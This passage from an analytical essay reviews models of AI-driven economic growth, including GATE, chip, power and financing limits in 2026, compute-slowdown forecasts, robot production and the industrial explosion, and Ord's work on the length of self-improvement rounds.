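About 30% of the stock also wears out every year. The formula may restrict growth too much, because under it the actual growth of AI computation since 2022 would have required paying about 21 times the normal price.

In GATE, research on chips has a long-run return of 5.2. Forethought's estimate is based on the same earlier work by Davidson, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence. Despite the high long-run return, spending ten times as much per year on chip research raises the speed of progress by only 38% at first. The return is high because ideas get harder to find very slowly, so the extra spending continues to speed up progress for a long time.

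*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models a world economy that can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% once it can do 50–70%. Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic in three ways at once: investors are unsure how much AI can automate, AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and explosive around full automation.

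GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, the same as Kording and Marinescu's between intelligence and physical production, so neither model has weaker bottlenecks. Their results differ because in GATE the stock of machines grows with output and AI can eventually do every task, neither of which happens in Kording and Marinescu's simulations.

Some of GATE's results are clearly wrong as predictions. In the default simulation, the best policy for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The simulated world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho thought extremely unlikely. They could not fully explain the gap in investment, but concluded that people should not be confident either that explosive growth will happen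 or that it is impossible.

Some of GATE's assumptions slow growth. The model has no technological progress outside AI, and it practically rules out a software-only explosion, because software could improve that quickly only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year. But it also assumes that AI can replace people in any job without a robot body, so an AI plumber needs only a chip to fix a pipe. If AI workers also needed robots for physical jobs, growth would depend on how fast the economy could build both chips and robots.

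## Chips, electricity and money: how fast AI's physical inputs grow in 2026

A feedback loop that runs through chips can go no faster than companies can make, house and power the chips. Epoch AI measures the world's supply in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would provide the same computing power. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million of them were running, because new chips can take three to six months to go into service.

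### A slower doubling time

Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. This average includes the boom after the release of ChatGPT. The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The stock cannot grow faster than its additions for long, so its growth has been falling towards that rate. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the latest yearly growth in capacity is 2.6-fold, a doubling time of almost nine months.

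It is too early to say whether growth is still slowing. Growth appears to be slowing in the latest data, but the change is not statistically significant, and the data end before Nvidia recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

Computing capacity at the leading AI companies has grown faster than the total. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a fourfold increase each year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computation in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

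### More chips and better chips

More chips need more factories and power stations, but a better chip design may add computing power without either. The table compares growth in computing power with growth in the number of chips and the electricity they need. The first row adds up Epoch AI's sales estimates for Nvidia's chips and Google's, called TPUs.

| | Computing power | Number of chips | Electricity |
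|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Google chips sold per quarter, early 2023 to the third quarter of 2024 | 8.7-fold | 5.1-fold | 6.4-fold |
| Google chips shipped by Broadcom, second to third quarter of 2026 | 2-fold | 1.65-fold | – |
| OpenAI's data centres, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 17-fold | – | 9.5-fold |

About three-quarters of the growth in the first two rows, measured in doublings, came from more chips. That share understates the physical expansion, because newer chips tend to be bigger and use more power (an H100 uses 700 watts, its predecessor 400). Electricity accounts for about 80–85% of the growth in the first and third rows. The computation used to train notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also attributes mainly to larger machines.

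If the number of chips and their power supply stopped growing, better chips would sustain only a small part of the recent growth in computing capacity. At OpenAI, computing power per watt improved by about a third each year. At that rate, capacity would double every two and a half years, rather than every nine months.

### The supply chain, from lithography to power stations

The lead times below come mostly from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). They run from the decision to invest until the new capacity is working, unless otherwise noted in the table.

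| Stage | Lead time | What could relieve a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon | 12–18 months for delivery | Using existing machines for AI chips instead of phone chips |
| Upgrade of an existing chip factory | about 2 years | Ordering equipment before demand is certain |
| New factory for the most advanced chips | 4–5 years | Faster permits |
| Data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years | Reusing old industrial buildings |
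| Data centre needing a gigawatt or more | 1–3 years | Opening one building at a time |
| Large power station | 2–3 years, though past ones took 2–6 | Small gas turbines on site, reopening closed plants |

A processor that leaves the chip factory still needs packaging and memory before a data centre can use it. Packaging joins the processor to its memory so closely that data can move between them quickly. Manufacturers make this memory, called high-bandwidth memory, by stacking memory chips.

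Packaging plants do not need the most advanced lithography, so companies can usually expand them faster than chip factories. Memory production is harder to expand. Manufacturers can switch some production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind, but that leaves less for phones and computers. Beyond that, they need new factories. Between 2010 and 2020, American chip factories of all kinds took about two and a half years to build, not counting permits.

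New computing capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025, so the supply of packaging and memory must have grown quickly too. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, at least as much as all the H100s that the manufacturer TSMC made in 2024.

Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that use of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, although rents normally fall as chips age. In November, demand still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

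The time it takes to build a data centre varies a lot with effort and money. Elon Musk's company xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Meta's Hyperion, planned for more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so construction of individual sites has kept pace with chips so far.

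Epoch AI argued that lead times would nonetheless slow the growth of computing, because each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds about a year to the lead time. A company that needs a few thousand chips can rent them at once, but one that needs tens of millions has to wait for new chip factories. Investors are also likely to pay for a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so longer lead times delay every later round. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend suggested.

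The prediction was too cautious for 2026. It started from spending at OpenAI that grew about 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Investors evidently did not wait for each round of results. They could judge by revenue instead, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. However, the longest lead times in the table have hardly been tested, because they apply to factories and power stations that companies would need only for the next tenfold increase.

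### Electricity and local opposition

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then would need about 22 gigawatts. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared the power capacity of the world's AI chips to New York State's peak demand of around 30 gigawatts. The largest site on Epoch AI's list is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

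These amounts are still small compared with the world's electricity supply. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that all data centres, most of which did not run AI at the time, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts.

That projection is incompatible with the current growth of AI chips. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and computing power per watt improves by a third, the need for electricity almost doubles every year:

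| End of year | Power needed by AI chips if the trend continues |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 gigawatts |
| 2026 | about 42 |
| 2027 | about 80 |
| 2028 | about 150 |
| 2029 | about 290 |
| 2030 | about 550 |

If the trend continued, AI would need more electricity by the end of 2030 than the United States uses on average today. In 2028, it would pass the agency's 2030 figure for all data centres. Data centres don't always run at full capacity, but accounting for that would delay the date by only a year or so. Either power companies build much faster than the agency expected, or the growth in chips slows before the end of the decade.

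The agency also estimated that a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years to build, longer than any stage in the supply chain table except a new chip factory. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site with gas turbines, which is how xAI started Colossus quickly. They can also agree to cut consumption during the few hours a year when the grid is close to its limit. Both methods work well for one data centre but are harder to use on a large scale, because turbine makers have backlogs too and flexible consumption doesn't add any power stations.

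AI chips are so concentrated in the United States that conditions there matter more than the world total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Residents near planned American data centres often object to them. According to figures from The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years.

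That is a small loss so far. The industry was on course to spend almost $1 trillion in 2026 alone, and a company that loses one site can often build on another. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, $85 billion would buy less than 3 gigawatts. Opposition could have a larger effect if it spread to whole states or to the power lines and power stations that many data centres share.

### When spending nears a large share of national income

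Someone also has to pay for the factories and power lines. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and has recently grown by about 70% a year. In 2026, global spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching 1% of world output, or about 3% of American GDP.

The table below projects spending at two growth rates, assuming that the economy grows by 5% a year in money terms. In the first case, spending keeps growing by 70% a year. In the second, it grows fast enough to quadruple computing capacity every year, as OpenAI has done. Since a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year, spending has to roughly triple each year to achieve this.

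| Year | Spending grows by 70% a year: share of world output | Same, compared with American GDP | Capacity quadruples every year: compared with American GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 2027 | 1.6% | 5% | 9% |
| 2028 | 2.6% | 8% | 26% |
| 2029 | 4.2% | 13% | 76% |
| 2030 | 6.9% | 21% | over 200% |

Total investment in the United States, including houses, roads and machines, is about a fifth of GDP. AI spending would match that by 2030 in the first case and pass it in 2028 in the second. These dates depend on how quickly chips improve. In 2025 capacity grew faster than 70% more spending and 30% more computation per dollar would explain, so the true gain per dollar may have been higher. But even if a dollar bought 60% more computation every year, spending in the second case would pass a fifth of American GDP in 2029.

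The leading AI companies can delay this limit because they use only part of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the operating capacity at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and their capacity grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on, their capacity can grow no faster than the total.

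Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in that spending would then depend on borrowing, selling shares or slowing other investment. Lenders and shareholders can provide a great deal of money, but they will eventually expect a return, which has to come from what customers pay for AI.

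Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the April 2026 model of feedback loops, calls this problem "running out of GDP" in the title of a forthcoming paper. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the concern as productivity growing too slowly to pay for ever larger investments in AI research. Halperin's subtitle, "Straight lines to long timelines", points to the arithmetic in the table, since a straight line on a logarithmic chart of spending cannot continue once it reaches the size of the economy.

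If spending on chips stayed at a fixed share of the economy from 2027 onwards, computing capacity would keep growing. The amount added each year would rise by about 37% annually, because spending would grow by 5% and the same money would buy 30% more capacity. If no chips wore out, growth in the total stock would slow over several years, from about 1.8-fold in the first year to 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, before settling at 37% a year.

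Spending on AI can keep growing this fast in the long run only if the economy grows faster too. In Davidson and colleagues' model and in GATE, AI raises output early enough to pay for the next round of chips. The data for 2026 do not show this happening yet, since spending on AI has grown far faster than the economy.

### How much a slowdown would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computation would affect AI's abilities. It uses a measure from the evaluation group METR called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI can complete with 50% reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

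In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Researchers improve A with experimental compute E alone:

Y = (A·C)^γ

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The second equation is Jones's research equation with experiments in place of researchers. Once growth is steady, A grows λ/β times as fast as E, where λ/β is the return to research. If training and experiments always receive the same shares of computation, then

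growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

Computation therefore contributes to progress in two ways, through bigger training runs and better algorithms. If its growth rate halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. If computation doubles every year instead of quadrupling, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month would then take about five years instead of two and a half.

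Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | If the old trend continues | With OpenAI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of one month at 50% reliability | 2029 | 2033 |
| Tasks of one month at 80% reliability | – | 7 years later than the trend |

Harder milestones have longer delays because AI is further from reaching them when the slowdown starts. AI can do week-long tasks before growth slows much, so the slowdown delays that milestone by only about two years.

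To check the first equation, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, a slowdown would delay week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

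The second equation has much less support. Computation and the time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, as did the number of researchers and much else, so data from those years cannot be used to determine what a slowdown would do. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute to better algorithms. In that version, halving the growth of computation lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

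Neither version includes AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute improves algorithms, and they state that this rules out a self-sustaining acceleration on existing chips. Their delays are for the case where the compute objection from the software debate is right, and are too long if more and better thinking can replace experiments. OpenAI's 2025 forecast may also be out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since expanded their plans.

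### Which limits come first, and what software can do about them

Over the next several months, the supply of finished chips and of data centres with electricity determines how much computing capacity can run. Spending more money can do little to change this, because most of the chips that will come into use in that period are already on order. Even so, the world's computing capacity would grow about 4.5-fold in 19 months at the current rate. The calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months, leaves out these new chips.

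Over two to five years, the slower stages matter more: advanced chip factories, transmission lines, power stations and investors' willingness to pay. The electricity needs and spending in the two tables both become implausibly large between 2028 and 2030, so growth of 2.6-fold a year probably ends around then unless AI has started to speed up the economy.

The limits on equipment don't have to last for decades, because companies can build any number of chip factories and power lines in ten years. The financing limit could last that long, because spending held to a fixed share of a slow-growing economy can grow only slowly.

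Software can relieve a shortage of chips for running AI more easily than a shortage of chips for research. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running an AI at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI also reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The count of H100-equivalents therefore understates how much useful work the chips can do. Chips remain scarce because customer demand has grown enough to use up these gains.

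If the leading AI companies' computation grew by 37% a year instead of fourfold, and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow about 4-fold a year instead of 12-fold. Measured in doublings, AI progress would continue at 57% of its former speed. If better algorithms depend entirely on experimental compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, progress would fall to about 22% of its former speed. Software would have to improve almost ninefold a year to make up completely for the missing chips. Ho estimates that software has recently improved about tenfold a year, which would be enough only if that rate held up while companies had far fewer new chips for experiments.

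## Robots and factories: how fast the physical economy could expand

Kording and Marinescu's saturation argument holds only as long as physical production stays scarce. If AI could control robots that build factories and more robots, physical production might grow quickly too. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, call this an industrial explosion. They expect it to start later and be slower than an intelligence explosion, because a company can run millions of copies of a newly trained AI but would need years to build millions of robots.

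### From instructed workers to factories that copy themselves

In the first stage, people still do the physical work. They wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each worker and plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three guesses: individual workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken the office jobs.

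The tenfold figure is probably too high. Doubling the number of workers without adding machines would less than double output, raising it by 62% if the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.7. The threefold gain for firms comes from comparing average firms with the best ones, but good management explains only part of that gap. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes AI could remove only about a third of the productivity differences between factories.

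In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly robots and factories could then double with today's physical technology.

Davidson and Hadshar begin with existing factories. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion, a rate that matches the value of that capital in about two years. Workers earned roughly half of the value added, but factories without people could run day and night. Better management by AI might multiply production by another two to four times. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

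The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories costs more than renting space, and building them quickly adds to the cost, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Accounting for cheap AI engineers lowers it to about one year.

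Davidson and Hadshar rightly put less weight on this second method. A worker earns $40,000 partly because they have machines to work with, so a hundred million robots added without new machines would each bring in far less.

Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In related industries, costs usually halve after one to ten doublings of production, and Davidson and Hadshar expect robot costs to halve after one to five. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that halving the cost also halves the doubling time.

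| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until there are 1,000 times as many robots |
|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

This works only if mines, power stations and everything else that robots need become cheaper at a similar rate.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days to weeks as the limit. Fruit flies show that such speeds are physically possible, but they don't have to produce steel or microchips, and nobody knows how to build a machine that can make such products and also copy itself that quickly.

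### Counting the whole supply chain

A factory cannot double in size unless the mines and power stations that supply it also grow. Suppose a machine factory worth $1 million makes $1 million of machines and factory buildings a year. If it reinvests everything, it doubles in about 8 months. If every such factory also needs $1 million of mines and power stations, the same output must expand both, and doubling takes about 17 months.

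In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder calculated the fastest rate at which the whole American economy could copy itself if robots and AI did all the work with 2017 production methods. He used official tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. The results below allow for costlier mining and for construction delays.

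| Use of output | Doubling time if factories run as in an emergency | If they never stop |
|---|---|---|
| All reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Part of it consumed | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Robots hardly limit growth in this calculation. A $30,000 robot that replaces workers costing $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks, yet the economy still takes about a year to double because factories and power stations limit the pace. Ignoring delays and assuming today's working hours, the doubling time is about 14 months if robots and computing cost nothing and 15 months at Binder's central prices. Binder writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that even a tenfold increase in these costs would make no significant difference, but in his own tables the doubling time rises to just over two years.

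Today's economy also makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow this fast at once. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) illustrates the transition with a simple equation. Let K be the capital of a fully automated sector that reinvests everything and grows at rate g, while the rest of the economy, with output Y, contributes a fraction s of that output each year:

dK/dt = g·K + s·Y

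The economy's contribution to the sector matters most at the start. After that, the sector grows mainly from its own output. Total output doubles in about five years if the economy contributes 13% of its output, and still doubles in about twelve years if it contributes only 0.1%.

In Binder's detailed model, energy production is the slowest essential industry to expand, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. If people reinvest half of all output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

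If physical work were fully automated, the saturation argument would therefore hold fairly well for a few years and then weaken. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5 between intelligence and physical production, unlimited intelligence could at most double output. That ceiling rises in proportion to physical production, so it would reach about four times today's output after 4.3 years and eight times after 6.6.

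All of this starts from the point when robots can do every job in the supply chain, and Binder does not estimate when that will be. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### Robots in 2026

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the number would double in eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029, so it does not foresee a sudden acceleration.

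China installed 354,000 industrial robots, 20% more than the year before, while installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports in *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) that China's stock of factory robots doubled from one million to two million between 2021 and 2024. But even in China, the IFR expects yearly growth of only 5–10% until 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

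Newer kinds of robots are growing faster. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated production in 2025 and its recent doubling times:

| Robots | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

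The growth in humanoids is weak evidence of demand for their labour. Denain and Rivière write that most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work, and that customers buy them mainly for research and marketing. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers, but a robot that needs help every ten minutes does not replace a worker. Demonstrations don't show how often a robot drops a shirt or whether it can work a whole shift without help.

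Sales of working robots outside factories are more informative. IFR reports that companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024. Nearly half of them move goods, which is only a small part of the work a factory or building site requires.

Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree and a reported target price of $20,000 for Tesla's adult-sized Optimus. The advocacy group RethinkX, in *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026), puts the cheapest full-size models well under $20,000 and the most expensive industrial ones in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

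### Does the price of robots show slow progress?

Kording and Marinescu cite the price of industrial robots as evidence that physical technology improves slowly. According to *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, the average price fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, in 2015 dollars, and the decline is slowing. That is a drop of about 5% a year. They say the price of a given AI task halves about every six months.

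Their source for robot prices is a 2021 document from the investment firm ARK Invest, so the last few years of the series must be forecasts. ARK's forecasts have a poor record. In *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, ARK expected companies to buy 3.4 million robots in 2025 at less than $11,000 each, but companies installed less than a fifth of that number.

The $20,000 figure is still plausible. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values a year's installations at $16.7 billion. Factories installed roughly 545,000 robots in 2024, so this works out to about $31,000 each, or $23,000 in 2015 dollars. The starting point is less certain, because a McKinsey estimate in Assembly Magazine's *Non-Automotive Manufacturing Sectors Flocking to Robotics* (2019) puts the fall in the average price at only 50% over 30 years.

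The price of a robot also leaves out other costs and improvements in performance. The consulting firm BCG reported in 2015 that the sensors, screens and safety barriers around a robot typically cost more than the robot itself. The cost of installing and programming a spot-welding robot had fallen from $81,000 to $46,000 in ten years, and the performance of robot systems had improved by about 5% a year. The price for a given performance therefore fell by about 10% a year, twice as fast as the price alone but still far more slowly than for AI.

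Robot hardware may have improved slowly in the past partly because production grew slowly. If costs depend on how many robots manufacturers have built, as ARK and Davidson and Hadshar assume, a sudden increase in demand would make them fall sooner. Kording and Marinescu's comparison shows that robot hardware has improved much more slowly than AI, but that might not continue if robots could suddenly do most manual jobs. For decades robots could neither see nor plan, so engineers had to program every movement, and cheaper arms did little to change that. In Binder's calculation, robots are already cheap enough for rapid growth, but they can't yet do the work.

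### The fastest expansions on record

China's economy grew nearly 10% a year for decades, doubling about every seven years. At the rate of its best single years, it would double in five. No large economy has come close to doubling every year.

Production of single goods has grown much faster. Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after wars suddenly raised demand.

| Product | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time afterwards |
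|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold a year | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

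In wartime, car factories switched to making military vehicles, and workers and steel came from the rest of the economy. Doubling the whole economy at once can't work this way, because no other sector is left to supply them. The wartime figures are therefore good evidence of how fast robot production could grow, but weak evidence of how fast the whole economy could. But China and the wartime economies needed people for every new factory, so their growth rates are not an upper limit for an economy that can build robots to do the work.

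80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make 100 million to one billion robots a year if they were converted as factories were in the Second World War. A shortage of parts would keep output far below that. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière calculate that current reducer production is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

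Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become useful enough to cause a huge jump in demand at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly make 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, and 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. If ten million robots ran day and night and each replaced four workers, they would do the work of 40 million people, a small addition to the billions who do physical work today. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build robots, which would matter more after the first few years.

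### Materials, delays and demand

A shortage of metals would probably not stop growth during the first several doublings. Copper is among the harder cases. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital means mining about as much again. The average ore has fallen from 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% now, and an economy ten times as large would need ores of about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is inside ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But mining is only about 1% of economic output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder finds that scarcer metals would lengthen a doubling time of almost 11 months by about a week.

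Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. The final limit on energy is far off, since 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body.

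Construction delays slow growth more when the economy could otherwise grow faster. If factories produce new capital equal to their own value every year, the capital stock doubles in about 8 months when new capital works immediately, but in almost 20 months when it takes two years to start working. Making the factories ten times as productive would cut the doubling time to 25 days without the delay, but only to about seven and a half months with it.

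China can build a car factory in six to nine months, while similar projects elsewhere usually take two years or more. Binder's fastest estimates, doubling times of four to eight months, assume that permits take no time and that robots match the fastest construction on record. They also assume a return to older production methods, some from 1947, that used more workers and less machinery. Engineers would need time to adapt these methods to robots through physical trial and error. Concrete also has to harden, and a new chip factory needs many production runs before most of its chips work. Even with wartime urgency and government money, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

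Commenters on Binder's work suspect that advanced chips would be the bottleneck. He replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could afford to overbuild them. But extra spending does not help if only a few companies can make an essential machine, and Binder conceded that his industry categories could hide such a case. Older chips would be easier to make in large numbers, but they would have to be powerful enough to control robots.

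Governments could refuse permits or ban the robots. Binder expects the factories would then move to a more permissive state or country, which would soon be much richer. This is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would be permanent. It is a weaker reason to doubt that governments could cause delays of a few years, because power lines and mines cannot easily move.

Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double more than three times before people had all they wanted. Most people could not afford that standard, though, unless they owned some of the machines or received part of the income. Governments in an arms race could also keep buying long after consumers had enough.

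## Mid-2026: time lags and other conditions the models had left out

Training AI models, like building factories, slows the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues point out that training a leading model can take three months or more, and that a better training algorithm doesn't make the AIs doing the research any smarter until someone has trained a model with it. In most models of self-improvement, there is no such delay, and every small gain immediately helps to find the next one. In the second half of 2026, Toby Ord, Phil Trammell and Karthik Tadepalli each examined a simplification of this kind.

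### Growth without infinity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. Suppose an AI system improves itself once every three months, and each time its capability A rises by A²:

new A = A + A²

| Months | Capability | Compared with three months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 2 times |
| 6 | 6 | 3 times |
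| 9 | 42 | 7 times |
| 12 | 1,806 | 43 times |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 1,807 times |

The factor that multiplies capability keeps rising from round to round, so capability eventually overtakes any exponential, for which the factor is constant. Capability is still finite at every date, because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount. If the same rule applied continuously, capability would become infinite after three months, by which time it has only doubled in the table.

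Ord proves that a singularity requires the rounds of self-improvement to shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Rounds that last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. A thousand of them take 7.5 years, a million take 14, and the total has no limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, even small and diminishing gains produce a singularity, as long as their total grows without limit.

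Growth that reaches a singularity in this sense can be slower than growth that never does. Ord compares two loops. The figures here assume that capability starts at 1 and the first round takes one year. In one loop, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. This loop never reaches a singularity, but after four rounds, or about two years, capability is a number with 620 digits. In the other loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to capability. Capability is only about 70 after 50 years, and the loop reaches a singularity after about 101 years.

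### What sets the length of a round

According to Ord, a round of self-improvement can take decades if it involves developing a successor to today's most advanced lithography, months if it involves training a better model, and seconds if it involves writing a better scaffold. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably run out of useful changes if the model itself stays the same.

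If each round makes AI 50% better, the first round takes a year, and every later round is 20% shorter than the one before, with no minimum length, capability becomes infinite after five years. If no round can take less than a month, the loop reaches that limit after four years and eight months, when AI is 130 times better than at the start. At five years, the date of the supposed singularity, AI is about 660 times better. It then keeps improving 130-fold every year, an extremely fast but constant growth rate. Ord considers a path like this plausible, with growth levelling off later as AI approaches some ceiling.

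This result changes the forecasts of when output becomes infinite. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, that happens within six years, and most of the margin above the threshold comes from chip research. An advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so six years is barely enough for one round of new factories. Better chip designs for existing factories take less time, but companies still need months to develop and manufacture them.

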